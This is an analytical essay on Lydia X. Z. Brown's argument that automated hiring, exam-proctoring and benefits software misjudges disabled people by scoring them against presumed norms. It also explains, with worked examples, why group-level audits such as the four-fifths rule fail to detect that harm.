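# Lydia X. Z. Brown's argument that disabled people are treated as statistical outliers

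## Who Brown is and what the argument claims

Lydia X. Z. Brown is an American lawyer, community organizer and teacher of disability studies who works on how automated decisions affect disabled people. Brown, born in 1993, is autistic, uses they/them pronouns, and now goes by the name Ly Xīnzhèn M. Zhǎngsūn Brown. Employers, schools and state agencies use software to rank job applicants, monitor students during exams and set the hours of home care a person receives. Brown argues that such software compares each person with a presumed norm, the behaviour, appearance or performance it treats as typical or desirable, and so misjudges people whose bodies and minds work differently. Brown and their co-authors add that the usual check for bias, which compares average results between groups, misses much of this harm. They want disabled people to be judged individually and to be able to opt out of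 automated tests.

### Career

Before working on algorithms, Brown represented disabled students whom schools had restrained, secluded or pushed out. They did this as a fellow at the Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law, a legal advocacy group in Washington. In 2019 Georgetown's law school hired them to co-lead a project on algorithmic fairness and disability rights. The Georgetown Institute for Tech Law & Policy's announcement, *Justice Catalyst Fellow Lydia X. Z. Brown Joins Institute Project*, lists employment and benefits determinations among the settings Brown would study.

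Alexandra Givens had started that project, with support from the Ford Foundation, because she saw people discussing racial and gender bias in algorithms but leaving out disability. When Givens became head of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on technology policy, she took the project with her, and Brown became a policy counsel there. The two told this story on a CDT podcast, where Brown also recalled applying for many shop jobs in high school. The applications repeatedly included an on-screen personality test, and in four years nobody called back. Brown said the experience "does leave you wondering" but did not claim that the tests were the reason.

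At CDT, Brown wrote mostly with co-authors. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) examined lawsuits against states that had let algorithms decide how much care disabled people get at home. A report on hiring software came out soon afterwards and, according to We Count's summary, *Algorithm-Driven Hiring Tools*, included steps for employers and vendors to take. *Ableism And Disability Discrimination In New Surveillance Technologies* (Brown, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) covered schools, the criminal legal system, health care and the workplace. Because these reports have several authors, Brown's own wording is easier to find in interviews and talks.

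Brown later became director of public policy at the National Disability Institute, which works on the economic position of disabled people, but it is doubtful that they still hold that post. Two undated profiles, Georgetown University's *Ly Xīnzhèn Zhǎngsūn Brown* and Financial Health Network's *Ly Xīnzhèn M. Zhǎngsūn Brown*, list it as current. The newest dated biography, in the University of Washington's *What Does Law Mean in Crisis* (2026), omits it and describes Brown as an assistant teaching professor of disability studies at Georgetown University and the founding executive director of The Autistic People of Color Fund, a mutual-aid organization. Those are probably their main posts now.

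### Ableism, rights and justice

Ableism means valuing people by how closely their bodies and minds match a presumed norm, together with the discrimination that follows. In *Disability Discrimination and Automated Surveillance Technologies*, a 2022 podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Brown similarly defined it as a value system that "assigns or removes value from people" according to characteristics that are "actual or presumed". So a person can suffer from ableism without being disabled, if others think they are. An employer's idea of a productive worker, or a school's idea of a student who poses no threat, is enough to cause it, even if nobody feels hostile. In Brown's account, algorithms reflect those ideas and then impose them on everyone the software affects.

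Brown distinguishes between two movements that outsiders tend to confuse. In *Disability Justice and Tech*, an interview with the Social Science Research Council (Brown, 2022), they say that disability rights uses law and policy to change the conditions in which disabled people live, while disability justice tries to change the values that shape how a society thinks about disability. In *Nothing About Us Without Us*, the blogger lagphase traces disability justice to a group of activists around the performance project Sins Invalid in 2005, who felt that the rights movement attended mostly to straight white men with physical disabilities.

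The difference has practical consequences for facial recognition. Someone working from a disability rights perspective will ask whether the software recognizes disabled people's faces as well as anyone else's. Brown told CSIS that they suspect it does not, but acknowledged that there is little data. They also asked what would happen if it did, since police could then more reliably identify protesters and people from communities already under suspicion. In the Social Science Research Council interview, Brown, who wants policing and prisons abolished, said more bluntly, "I don't want the carceral state to be 'fair' to disabled people".

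Brown complains that many algorithms misjudge disabled people, and that some would be objectionable even if they judged everyone correctly. The argument about norms belongs mainly to the first complaint, and its remedies (an individual assessment, a changed test, a different route to the same decision) are ones a disability-rights lawyer would use. Someone who holds the second complaint could accept all of those remedies and still think them far too modest.

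### The claim about norms

Brown stated the argument most plainly in the November 2022 interview. They began with software that screens résumés for keywords, then moved to what they called more complex tools, which claim to read sentiment from recorded video answers or to measure how impulsive, creative or risk-taking an applicant is. Brown said that all of these judge how someone performs by comparison with a "perceived or presumed norm". They said disabled people are outside that norm "by definition", so the software is more likely to label a disabled applicant as unsuccessful, as having a bad personality or as a poor fit, or to flag them for scrutiny and perhaps punishment.

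Brown uses the phrase "by definition" twice in that passage, once about algorithms and once about people. The claim about algorithms is nearly a truism, since a program cannot score anyone without some standard to score against. The claim about people is too strong if taken literally, because whether someone falls outside the norm depends on what the particular tool measures. A program that counts keywords may not distinguish a wheelchair user's résumé from anyone else's, and a deaf applicant may do well on a written test and badly on one that analyses speech. Brown's sentence does hold by definition in one sense, since societies class people as disabled by reference to some idea of a normal body and mind, but software doesn't necessarily apply that same idea.

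A remark Brown made to CSIS the same year is easier to defend because it is conditional. Brown said that if a student's way of using exam software departs from the norm, then "by definition, by design, the software will pick up on that deviation" and attach some level of suspicion to it. Here Brown describes what happens to people who depart from the norm, without claiming how many disabled people do. Brown also said that such a student must either disclose a disability beforehand, with no guarantee of an accommodation, or prove afterwards that they did not cheat.

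The word "norm" also has two meanings in these interviews. In exam monitoring, it means what most people do, such as staying in front of the screen. In Brown's résumé example, it means what the employer wants. A program may learn that an Ivy League degree makes a candidate more desirable, though most applicants don't have one, so the norm in this case is an ideal rather than an average.

### Whose word "outlier" is

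In statistics, an outlier is a data point far from most others. The word suits Brown's argument well, but Brown does not use it in the Social Science Research Council interview, the CSIS conversation, or the CDT podcast. In the interview and the CSIS conversation, Brown talks about norms and about people who fall outside them or deviate from them.

It is researchers in accessibility and inclusive design who use the word "outliers". Shari Trewin and her co-authors, whose work also deals with fairness in machine learning, urged developers to test their systems with diverse users, "particularly those deemed as outliers". Jutta Treviranus, who founded the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, spoke at a workshop held by W3C, the web standards body, about the discrimination that "small minorities and outliers, including people with disabilities" face from statistical methods themselves.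 She also mentioned that developers may throw out unusual data as noise. The Inclusive Design Research Centre now describes disabled people as living at the "statistical edges", far from the average and "from one another".

The terms "outlier" and "ableism" cover some of the same cases, but "outlier" describes where a person's data lie, while "ableism" describes what people value. The Ivy League graduate is an outlier in most pools of applicants and benefits from it. A disabled applicant can be rejected without being an outlier. Suppose a program learns from the past decisions of an employer who regularly rejected people with long gaps in their work history. An applicant who has such a gap because of illness resembles many earlier applicants who were rejected, so their data are not unusual, but the program has still learned an ableist standard. Treviranus's vocabulary explains how a system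 fails people who are rare in its training data, the examples from which it learned its patterns. Brown's covers that failure and also cases where the system has accurately learned an employer's prejudice.

### The argument in four premises

Put in order, from Brown's interviews and the work they did with colleagues, the argument runs like this:

1. A system that scores, ranks or flags people encodes a norm.
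2. Disabled people often depart from that norm for reasons irrelevant to the decision.
3. Statistics that compare groups do not reliably reveal the harm.
4. Disabled people therefore need individual judgment and a way out of the automated process.

Few researchers in the field would dispute the first premise, and Brown does not claim it as new. Brown credits scholars of race and technology, including Safiya Noble and Ruha Benjamin, with showing that algorithmic models treat white men's experience as the standard. The AI Now Institute (2019), a research group in New York, had already asked how to assess the "normative models encoded in AI systems" and how they affect disabled people. By the time Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri wrote *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, there was enough research on algorithms and ableist norms to need a systematic review. Givens gave a simple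 example on the Center for Democracy & Technology podcast. Some hiring tools compare each applicant's résumé with those of a company's current employees, and if the company has employed few disabled people, the comparison perpetuates their underrepresentation.

The second premise replaces Brown's "by definition" with "often", so it can be checked against evidence for each tool. The word "irrelevant" is equally important, because a low score is not a misjudgment if the job requires the ability that the test measures. In most of Brown's examples, what the tool measures is unrelated to what it is meant to judge. Some schools, for instance, install microphones meant to detect aggression, and Brown pointed out to CSIS that a student may speak loudly because of cerebral palsy, deafness or autism, none of which is evidence of violence.

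Brown's colleagues have supported the third premise at least as much as Brown has. In the CSIS conversation, Ridhi Shetty, a co-author at CDT, explained why disability is hard to measure. People hide it because of stigma, or do not know they have a disability because they were never diagnosed, and the same disability appears differently in different people. Brown added that disabled people have good reason to keep their data from researchers and companies. The host of Keep Me Posted (2021), introducing Brown on a podcast about benefits, similarly said that algorithms rely on patterns while disabilities are diverse and sometimes invisible. On the legal side, Brookings' *The EEOC wants to make AI hiring fairer for people with disabilities* explains that an employer can violate the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the 1990 law against disability discrimination, by wrongly rejecting one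 disabled applicant, even if its group statistics look fair.

The fourth premise is really the conclusion, and it doesn't follow from the other three. They show at most that automated judgments of disabled people are unreliable and that the standard check won't catch the errors. The argument for individual judgment must also assume that a person deciding case by case would do better. Brown's benefits work offers some support for this. In Arkansas, a nurse who had met the disabled person used to decide how many hours of care they needed, and the algorithm that replaced the nurse's judgment cut some people's hours nearly in half. But Brown also holds that ableism runs through all of society, which presumably includes nurses and hiring managers. When the CSIS host asked whether human oversight would solve the problem, Shetty said it was not enough for a person to sign off on the final decision.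 Shetty said somebody had to examine the tool before anyone bought it, and users should decline tools with a record of harm.

Disabled workers often lack an alternative to AI tools. National Disability Institute and New Disabled South's *The Intersection of Technology, Disability Rights and Worker Rights* draws on 30 interviews, nine focus groups and a national survey. The workers' concerns it lists include AI tools that come with no meaningful chance of an accommodation or a non-AI option.

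### The Seattle lecture of 2026

On 21 May 2026 Brown gave a public lecture in Seattle titled "What Does Law Mean in Crisis? How Crip Feminist Technoscience Will Save Us". "Crip" is a slur that disabled activists have reclaimed. Society + Technology at UW's *Registration open for ‘What Does Law Mean in Crisis?’* (2026) describes crip feminist technoscience as a method that draws on disabled people's knowledge to rethink what law can and cannot do about technology. According to the University of Washington abstract, the lecture would discuss "the promises and failures" of regulating automation, algorithmic assessment and generative AI.

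Kai Curry, who covered the evening for *Northwest Asian Weekly*, reports that Brown spoke of technology companies trying to diagnose depression, anxiety or disability from people's online behaviour alone, and of government-funded tools meant to identify people who might become violent. Curry names neither the companies nor the programs. Brown called this eugenics, using the word broadly for any sorting of people into the worthy and the unworthy. They also described law as a technology that people can use to do harm and that has served ableism. Curry also reports discussion of how AI data centers can end up in communities that others regard as "less than".

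Since 2022, Brown's emphasis has moved to their second complaint, which is about systems that work. A program that infers depression from someone's posts may be right, and the problem is then what its owner does with the answer. Brown had already raised this complaint in a 2022 post, quoted in a Center for Democracy & Technology email, that called disabled people "simultaneously hyper-surveilled and often erased". Their view of law now seems more pessimistic than in the benefits report, which studied how advocates had used the courts against state algorithms. Brown still told the Seattle audience that marginalized people should help to shape law and technology. Curry's account contains nothing about audits, accommodations or opting out, and no sign that Brown has withdrawn any step of the earlier argument.

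## How systems built on typical behaviour misjudge disabled people

Brown's second premise is that disabled people often depart from a system's norm for reasons irrelevant to the decision. Software can misjudge them in at least three ways. It may score people by how closely they resemble past successes, it may treat unusual behaviour as a sign of wrongdoing, or it may have been trained on too few people like them. Brown's examples mostly concern the first two, while the third point comes from Treviranus and other researchers in inclusive design. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix another.

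### Scoring people by resemblance

Givens gives the example of software that compares job applicants with a company's current employees. Brown (2021), in *Statement of Lydia X. Z. Brown*, told a California hearing on algorithms and bias that such software may look for honor societies, elite schools or leadership positions, which disabled people have had less chance of obtaining. It may also mark down gaps in work history, which are more common among disabled people because of illness and discrimination. The software can disadvantage disabled applicants in these ways without any information about disability.

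In automated video interviews, applicants record their answers, and software analyses their voice or face for signs of personality and ability. Brown testified that such programs rely on the assumption that successful employees make similar amounts of eye contact and speak in similar tones. But many autistic people and many blind people don't make typical eye contact, some people with depression speak in a flat, slow voice, and many deaf people have atypical-sounding speech.

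Systems built on typical behaviour could plausibly misjudge disabled people, though there is little evidence that any particular product has done so. Kornilov (2025), in *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate*, originally wrote that the hiring platform HireVue had abandoned facial expression analysis after research showed that it penalized autistic people. The outlet later corrected the article to say that HireVue dropped the feature in 2020 and that there is no evidence it penalized autistic people.

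Brown's examples of game-like tests involve two different errors. In one game, the applicant presses the spacebar to inflate a balloon, which supposedly reveals their appetite for risk. If the applicant has arthritis or a paralysed hand, the game measures hand movement instead. A reaction-time test may be accurate for an applicant with ADHD or anxiety, but the employer may wrongly assume that the job requires fast reactions. Brown thought it sensible to test delivery drivers on driving a truck, but not on their optimism or self-esteem.

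The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made a similar charge in a 2024 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about Aon Consulting, a large vendor of hiring tests. According to Kornilov, the ACLU alleged that Aon's products assess traits not clearly related to the job, such as positivity, liveliness and ambition, and can screen out disabled people. The ACLU's client was a biracial autistic applicant.

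Aon did not program its personality test, ADEPT-15, to detect disability, but Kornilov suggests that it could do so if its questions resemble diagnostic criteria, for instance by asking whether someone prefers to work alone. An autistic applicant who answers honestly would then look unlike the people the test is tuned to favour. Kornilov calls this "emergent ableism". The complaint is an allegation, however, and Kornilov says only that the test "may have functioned as a proxy screening tool".

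### Treating deviation as suspicious

Exam-proctoring software uses the webcam, microphone and keyboard to look for rule violations and atypical behaviour. Brown and colleagues argue that it is more likely to flag disabled students, because they may need longer bathroom breaks, a screen reader or dictation software. Their evidence consists of lawsuits, personal testimony and a National Disabled Law Students Association survey about remote proctoring for the 2020 bar exam. This evidence shows that students had specific and reasonable fears, but not how often the software flags disabled students compared with others.

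Courtney Bergan, whose experience the report describes, took the law school admissions test remotely. Bergan had permission for breaks to use the restroom and take medication, but the remote human proctor refused to allow them, and by the last section Bergan was clicking through answers just to finish. Bergan also has an eye condition that causes uncontrolled movement, and suspected that software would flag their later tests because of it.

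In a lawsuit that Brown and colleagues describe, three law graduates challenged California's refusal to change its remote exam rules, one of which required test-takers to stay in front of the camera for a whole section. Such a rule excludes people who have to leave the room, even if no machine learning is involved. *Setting the Record Straight*, the proctoring vendor Proctorio's reply to such criticism, points out that neurodiverse people can take a remote exam in a quiet place of their choosing. This is an advantage for some students, but it doesn't answer the complaint about what the software flags.

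Kao and Gillum, in *Methodology*, describe how the newsroom ProPublica bought an aggression-detecting microphone and tested it by recording 40 students aged 15 to 18 at two high schools. The algorithm raised 565 false alarms during about two hours in which groups played games such as Pictionary and nobody was aggressive. Shouts and screams caused 402 of them, loud discussion 75, laughter 43 and cheering 42. When pairs of students acted out angry scenes, the device missed 35 of the 65 screams and shouts that listeners judged aggressive. Two girls regularly set it off just by laughing, singing or speaking.

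These results support Brown's general complaint but undermine one detail. The example Brown gave CSIS depended on loudness, but Kao and Gillum report that the algorithm doesn't use volume, because volume varies with the speaker's distance. It responds to high pitch and to roughness or strain in the voice. A disability that strains the voice could still cause false alarms, but Kao and Gillum did not report results by disability.

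The microphone's makers trained it on clips labelled aggressive or non-aggressive, so it flags voices that resemble the aggressive ones rather than voices that are merely unusual. It often ignored high-pitched shrieks, and the manufacturer suggested that these might sound like the baby cries it had labelled harmless. Much like a hiring tool, the device scores resemblance to past examples, but the examples are of trouble rather than success.

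### Learning little about rare cases

A system can also fail disabled people without anyone having chosen a bad standard. Developers usually train a model to make as few errors as possible overall, so common cases count most. Suppose a system judges 98% of people with 95% accuracy and the remaining 2% with 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance for a yes-or-no decision. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 50, or 94.1%. Raising the small group's accuracy to 95% would add only 0.9 points to the total. Raising the majority's from 95% to 96% would add slightly more, 0.98 points, without helping the small group. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy therefore has little reason to notice the problem and a small incentive to improve results for the majority instead.

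Developers may also discard unusual data as noise before training, as Treviranus warned in *We Count*. In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example from speech recognition. People who stutter often have "blocks", moments when a word will not come out, and developers commonly trim parts of a recording that look like silence or non-speech. Tang and colleagues question this practice because people who stutter can recognize moments of stuttering that other listeners miss. A system trained on the trimmed recordings may never encounter the pauses that later cause a voice assistant to cut the speaker off.

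Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, wrote that disabled people might be overlooked as outliers even if they were in the training and evaluation data. They listed who might have trouble with face recognition, speech recognition and other kinds of AI, and presented the list as hypotheses to test.

### Evidence from disabled users

Researchers have tested some of those hypotheses, mostly on a small scale. The study closest to Brown's hiring examples is *Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024), which came from CDT after Brown's work there. The researchers recruited 17 disabled people, of whom 11 were seeking hourly jobs and six were lawyers or law students. Between November 2023 and May 2024, each participant attempted up to eight simulated hiring tests, including games, personality tests and a video interview with automated facial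 analysis, and then discussed the tests in an interview.

Only one of the seven participants with vision disabilities could complete an attention test. Two completed an arithmetic game, scoring in the 1st and 3rd percentiles. Of the seven with cognitive disabilities, one couldn't finish a test of judgment in workplace situations. Three scored below the 10th percentile, and the other three scored in the 22nd, 67th and 72nd percentiles. Fifteen people finished a test that asked them to name emotions in photographs, with an average accuracy of 31.2 out of 100. That average is hard to interpret because no non-disabled group took the same test.

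Many of the problems were with basic accessibility rather than a biased norm. Most blind and low-vision participants reported that their screen readers couldn't interpret the tests. One blind participant got through the balloon game by running text recognition on the screen and simulating mouse clicks, a technique they called intermediate to advanced. In the 2021 testimony, Brown treated inaccessible formats and unfair screening as separate kinds of discrimination, but an employer who sees only a 1st-percentile score can't tell which one produced it. Luria and colleagues warn that their results do not generalize to all disabled people, and they could not confirm that the practice tests were identical to those employers buy.

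A systematic review by Wang and colleagues narrowed 423 publications to 76 and identified 175 instances of harm. The largest category was service that works worse for disabled people. One wheelchair user's computer recognized their cat but not their face, and they could usually get it to work by climbing out of the chair onto the floor. The 175 instances are concerns raised in the literature, including theoretical scenarios as well as real systems, so the count doesn't show how common any of them is. The review also doesn't independently support Brown's argument about proctoring, because its example, Courtney Bergan's fear of being flagged, comes from the report by Brown and colleagues.

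Language models may also rank applicants lower merely for mentioning a disability. Luria and colleagues report that Glazko and colleagues found in 2024 that résumé sorters built on GPT-4 were biased against candidates whose awards or activities suggested a disability. This can happen even when an applicant's qualifications and test behaviour are typical. Because GPT-4 is now an old model, the finding doesn't show whether the tools employers currently use have the same bias, but it is a reason to test them.

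Tang and colleagues' paper is mainly a framework for designing AI around disabled people's experience, and it draws on the team's earlier research on sign language, blindness and stuttering. Its most useful evidence here concerns how systems can fail people with the same disability in different ways. Among people who stutter, those who repeat sounds may get more invented words in their automatic captions, while those who have more blocks may find that voice assistants interrupt them.

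### "By definition", one trait at a time

The evidence fits the cautious version of Brown's premise much better than the claim that disabled people fall outside the norm "by definition". Two of the seven people with cognitive disabilities in the CDT study scored well above the middle on the judgment test. Brown's own objection to statistical audits also supports the cautious version. In the 2021 testimony, they said there are "far too many types of disabilities" for such an audit to work, and that experiences differ even among people with the same disability. If disabilities are that varied, many of them will leave any given trait unchanged. Brown's objection is therefore inconsistent with the claim that every tool will classify all disabled people as abnormal.

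The testimony avoids this difficulty because it mostly discusses one disability at a time and qualifies its claims with "many" or "some". The defensible claim is that if a disability changes a trait that a tool measures, the person is likely to depart from the tool's norm on that trait. This is close to true by definition. Evidence about each tool is still needed to show whether the departure counts against the person and whether it matters for the job.

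The narrower claim still covers a lot of people, because employers measure many traits at once. If an applicant takes eight tests, and each has an independent one-in-five chance of measuring something their disability affects, the chance that at least one does is about 83%. These numbers are invented, and overlap between real tests would lower the figure. But if failing any one test is enough for rejection, a long series of tests can exclude most disabled applicants even though each test affects only a few. This seems to me to preserve most of what Brown wanted to claim with "by definition".

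### More data and more flexible models

One objection is that these systems are immature and that better data would fix them. Face recognition offers some support for this view. Brown and colleagues report that government tests in 2019 found the lowest accuracy for women of color, and that the 2022 tests found significant improvement. The tests did not cover disability, but they suggest that errors affecting a neglected group can shrink once developers pay attention.

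Developers can also change what they reward. In the example above, giving the two groups equal weight would put the system's score at 72.5%, and fixing performance for the small group would add 22.5 points instead of 0.9. Treviranus has tried a similar approach, which she calls the "lawnmower of justice". It cuts the top off the bell curve so that a model gains less from fitting the many people who resemble one another and has to fit people at the edges too. She describes it as a very early model and says that systems that give weight to the edges adapt better to change, but her talk gives no figures.

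The best-known story against relying on more data also comes from Treviranus. In 2015 she tested models for guiding automated vehicles through intersections. Her test case was a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards, and all of the models would have driven on and hit her. The developers told Treviranus to come back after the models had been trained on more data about wheelchair users. When she did, the models made the same decision with greater confidence, because they had learned that people in wheelchairs move forward. The anecdote is about old models, and footage of people travelling backwards might well have helped, but it shows how data about typical members of a group can make a system worse for the group's unusual members.

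More data can't correct a bad standard. If an employer rejects people with gaps in their work history, training a hiring program on ten thousand more of those decisions will only teach it to copy that preference more precisely. The labels in training data can also be wrong in less obvious ways. Tang and colleagues report that annotators who stutter disagreed with the existing labels on more than a quarter of the clips in a widely cited dataset of stuttered speech. Personalized models avoid some of these problems by learning from one person's recordings, and Tang and colleagues accept that this improves performance. But disabled users have to supply the recordings, which is extra work that other users don't face and is hardly practical for a hiring test that someone takes once.

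Kornilov is more optimistic and considers the technical methods "ready for deployment". One method changes a single fact, such as moving a tenant's rent payment from the 1st to the 5th, and checks whether their risk score changes. This can expose a dubious criterion without using anyone's medical records. Another trains a second model to predict who is disabled from the first model's scores. Training it requires knowing who is disabled, so this method still depends on data that people have good reasons to withhold. Kornilov gives no example of a hiring tool that either method has fixed.

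The objection is therefore strongest where the problem is that cases are rare, and weakest where the system has learned an employer's prejudice. Proctoring falls in between. With enough examples, software might learn that many people with uncontrolled eye movements are not cheating. But if one student's involuntary glance looks the same on camera as another's glance at hidden notes, no model can distinguish them using the video alone. It would need information about the student's eye condition, which the school can supply only if the student has disclosed it.

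## Why group-level audits and fairness metrics miss disability

An auditor has to know who is disabled to compare a system's average results for disabled and non-disabled people, and applicants often don't disclose this. Brown and their co-authors argue that the comparison would often fail even with that information, because an average for "disabled people" combines people a test shuts out with people it doesn't affect.

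### The four-fifths rule

The usual American standard for adverse impact comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted with other agencies in 1978. An auditor calculates the share of applicants selected from each group and divides it by the highest group's share. If an employer hires 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women, the ratio is 0.70. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer then has to show that the test is valid for the job. A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

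The rule does not apply to disability. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic groups, and they exclude employers' duties to disabled people under the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which covers federal agencies, contractors and recipients of federal money. But vendors adopted the formula as a general test of fairness. Brown, Shetty and Richardson objected to this in December 2020, in the CDT hiring report that We Count summarized. They wrote that when a tool fails the rule, the vendor will adjust it until the groups' rates are closer. They called this approach "poorly suited for disability" because a test may have no effect on some disabled people's scores but wrongly reject others.

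Suppose 1,000 people take a hiring test and 100 of them are disabled. Disability does not affect the results of 90 of those 100. It causes the other ten to fail, perhaps because the test requires rapid key presses, although some of them could do the job.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disabled | 900 | 270 | 30% |
| Disabled, unaffected by the test | 90 | 27 | 30% |
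| Disabled, shut out by the test | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All disabled applicants | 100 | 27 | 27% |

The ratio is 27% to 30%, or 0.90, so the test passes. If the other disabled applicants do as well as everyone else, the ratio is one minus the share of disabled applicants the test excludes, so a test could exclude 20 of the 100 and still pass.

Adjusting a tool that fails may not help the people it harms, either. If the test shuts out 30 of the 100 and the employer selects 21 of the other 70, the ratio is 0.70. If the employer selects three more from the 70, the ratio rises to 0.80 and the tool passes, even though the test still shuts out all 30.

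### Smaller groups

An auditor could instead check each disability separately, but people with the same diagnosis can be very different, and Brown, Shetty and Richardson add that a disability may affect the same person differently from day to day. There would also often be too few people with a given condition to compare.

If five applicants share a condition and a fair test selects 30% of all applicants, the chance that it rejects all five is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. Five rejections out of five are therefore only weak evidence of bias. If an auditor divides 100 disabled applicants into 20 conditions with five people each, a fair test will on average select nobody from three or four of the conditions. The four-fifths rule is misleading for groups this small. Selecting one applicant in five is a rate of 20%, which is only two-thirds of 30% and so fails the rule. A fair test will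 select one or none of the five about 53% of the time.

Larger samples make exclusion easier to detect. When a result is based on too few people, the EEOC guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from the same test used elsewhere, and a vendor that sells one test to hundreds of employers could combine their results. If a fair test passes 30% of people, the chance that it rejects everyone in a group of ten who share a condition falls to about 3%, so an auditor could detect total exclusion fairly easily. Partial exclusion is harder to detect. If a test halves people's chances to 15%, the auditor should expect one or two of the ten to pass, but a fair test will pass two or fewer about 38% of the time. Combining results also assumes that people with the same diagnosis are similar enough to count together, which Brown and their co-authors deny.

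### People who do not disclose

Auditors often can't find out who is disabled. The ADA bars employers from asking applicants, and Kornilov complains that the EEOC, in its 2022 guidance on AI and disability, assumed companies could audit their tools with data that the law forbids them to collect. Disclosure can also hurt an applicant's chances. Trewin (2018), in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, cites a field study in which cover letters that mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome drew 26% fewer positive responses from employers, though neither was likely to affect productivity in the job. White (2019), in *Fairness of AI for People with Disabilities*, adds that data gathered to make a system fairer can reveal who is disabled and expose them to discrimination.

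Missing data can bias an audit as well as make it imprecise. If the ten people shut out by the test in the example above are also the ones who don't disclose their disability, the auditor will count them as non-disabled. The selection rate is then 27 out of 90, or 30%, for disabled applicants and 270 out of 910, or 29.7%, for everyone else. The ratio is 1.01, so the test appears to favour disabled applicants slightly even though it shuts out a tenth of them.

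### The 2% bill

Brown's sharpest criticism of statistical audits concerned the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1241* (2020). Senator Lena Gonzalez introduced the bill as a way to reduce discrimination and open up better-paid jobs, according to San Francisco Bay View's *New California bill aims to eliminate racial and other biases in hiring* (2020). It would have required courts to presume that an employer's test did not discriminate against a protected class if the employer showed that the test was job-related, that pretesting had found no likely disparate impact, and that using the test had increased the hiring or promotion of that class. Each year, the employer would also have had to show either another such increase over the original workforce or no disparate impact. Disparate impact counted only if the class made up at least 2% of applicants, fell below the four-fifths ratio,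 and did so by a statistically significant margin.

In the 2021 testimony, Brown said that this would have given employers "a license to discriminate against disabled workers", because most of these workers have conditions that affect less than 2% of applicants. In the example above, the ten people the test shuts out make up 1% of the pool.

The bill left unclear whether "class" meant all disabled people or each condition. Disabled people as a whole would often exceed the 2% threshold, but then the average could hide the harm, as it does in the table. If each condition were a class, many would fall below the threshold. Brown's criticism therefore holds on either reading.

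Brown exaggerated in saying that the bill would "effectively" have given employers immunity from civil rights lawsuits. An applicant could have overcome the presumption with clear and convincing evidence that the employer had reason to expect the harm, though that is a demanding standard. The presumption also did not cover any class the employer had left out of pretesting, so a vendor that checked only race and sex could not have used it against a disability claim. The bill was no longer a threat when Brown testified. LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* lists it as dead, with no action after its referral to the Judiciary Committee in March 2020.

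Brown contrasted the bill with an existing California regulation, under which a disabled person need not produce statistical comparisons to show that a selection criterion screened them out. Brown praised the state for recognizing that such methods are "neither necessary nor proper" in disability cases. But the passage Brown quoted shows only that comparisons are not required, not that they are improper, so an applicant can still use them when they help. British law takes a similar position on indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage. Binns and Kirkham (2021) explain in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* that statistics can prove indirect discrimination but are not necessary.

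### Other measures of fairness

The four-fifths rule is one version of group parity, the idea that a system should select similar shares of each group. Trewin, then an accessibility researcher at IBM, tested this and other definitions of fairness on an imaginary job with 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled. An AI system chooses 20 people to interview, based partly on an online test. Five applicants use a screen reader or magnifier, and they take longer to finish because the test isn't fully accessible.

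Leaving disability out of the data doesn't protect these five, since their slow times can still exclude them. Group parity requires one disabled person among the 20, but any of the other 45 disabled applicants can fill that place. Trewin also points out that parity cannot allow for genuine differences between groups. An employer's low ratio may reflect a real job requirement rather than a bad test.

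An auditor could also compare error rates instead of selection rates. In hiring, the error rate would be the share of qualified people in each group whom the system wrongly rejects. Suppose that 30% of every group in the first example are qualified, and that the test picks exactly those people except when it shuts someone out. It then wrongly rejects three of the 30 qualified disabled applicants, or 10%, and none of the others. That is a much clearer warning than a ratio of 0.90. But employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done the job, so they usually cannot calculate this error rate. Comparing error rates is more practical for tasks like speech recognition, where an auditor can check the software's transcript against what the person said.

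Individual fairness is, in theory, the most promising of these ideas for disability. It requires a system to treat similar people similarly, and an auditor can test this without knowing who is disabled. But it is hard to decide who counts as similar. Trewin suggests comparing applicants by relevant experience and test scores, and warns that a measure such as time taken would reintroduce the bias. The test scores in her own example could easily do the same. If the online test gives lower scores to people who finish slowly, a screen-reader user will score lower than an equally capable sighted applicant. The auditor will then classify them as dissimilar and see nothing wrong when only one gets an interview.

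### Better audits

Some researchers would keep statistical audits but report the result for the disabled subgroup that does worst, instead of an average for all disabled people. In the first example, this would expose the 0% rate, but only if someone had already identified those ten people as a group. If the auditor instead searches through many small groups for the worst result, at least one group will usually do badly by chance, as happened with the 20 conditions.

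Reporting the worst result works much better when auditors can measure results for each person many times. One deaf speaker can record several hundred sentences, enough to estimate how often a speech recognizer fails for that person. A job applicant usually receives only one acceptance or rejection. Brown's argument against audits is therefore much stronger for hiring decisions than for software whose accuracy developers can measure for each person.

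Test profiles avoid the disclosure problem. Trewin proposes building sets of test cases that represent a broad range of disabled people and running them through the system. For résumé software, an auditor can submit two applications that differ only in a mention of disability, as the cover-letter study did with human employers, and repeat this thousands of times. Such tests can detect bias, as the evidence on GPT-4's résumé rankings shows. They are harder to build for games and video interviews, because the auditor has to imitate how a disabled person would move or speak. A profile of a "typical" autistic applicant would repeat the mistake Brown criticizes.

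Kornilov proposes grouping applicants by behaviour rather than diagnosis. An analyst might find a cluster of people who click irregularly or move through a test in an unusual order, then check whether they get worse results. Kornilov says that if they do, "discrimination is present". That goes too far, because some irregular clickers may be careless, but a bad result for a cluster is a good reason to examine the test. Clustering also depends on finding people who behave alike, so it may miss someone who behaves like nobody else.

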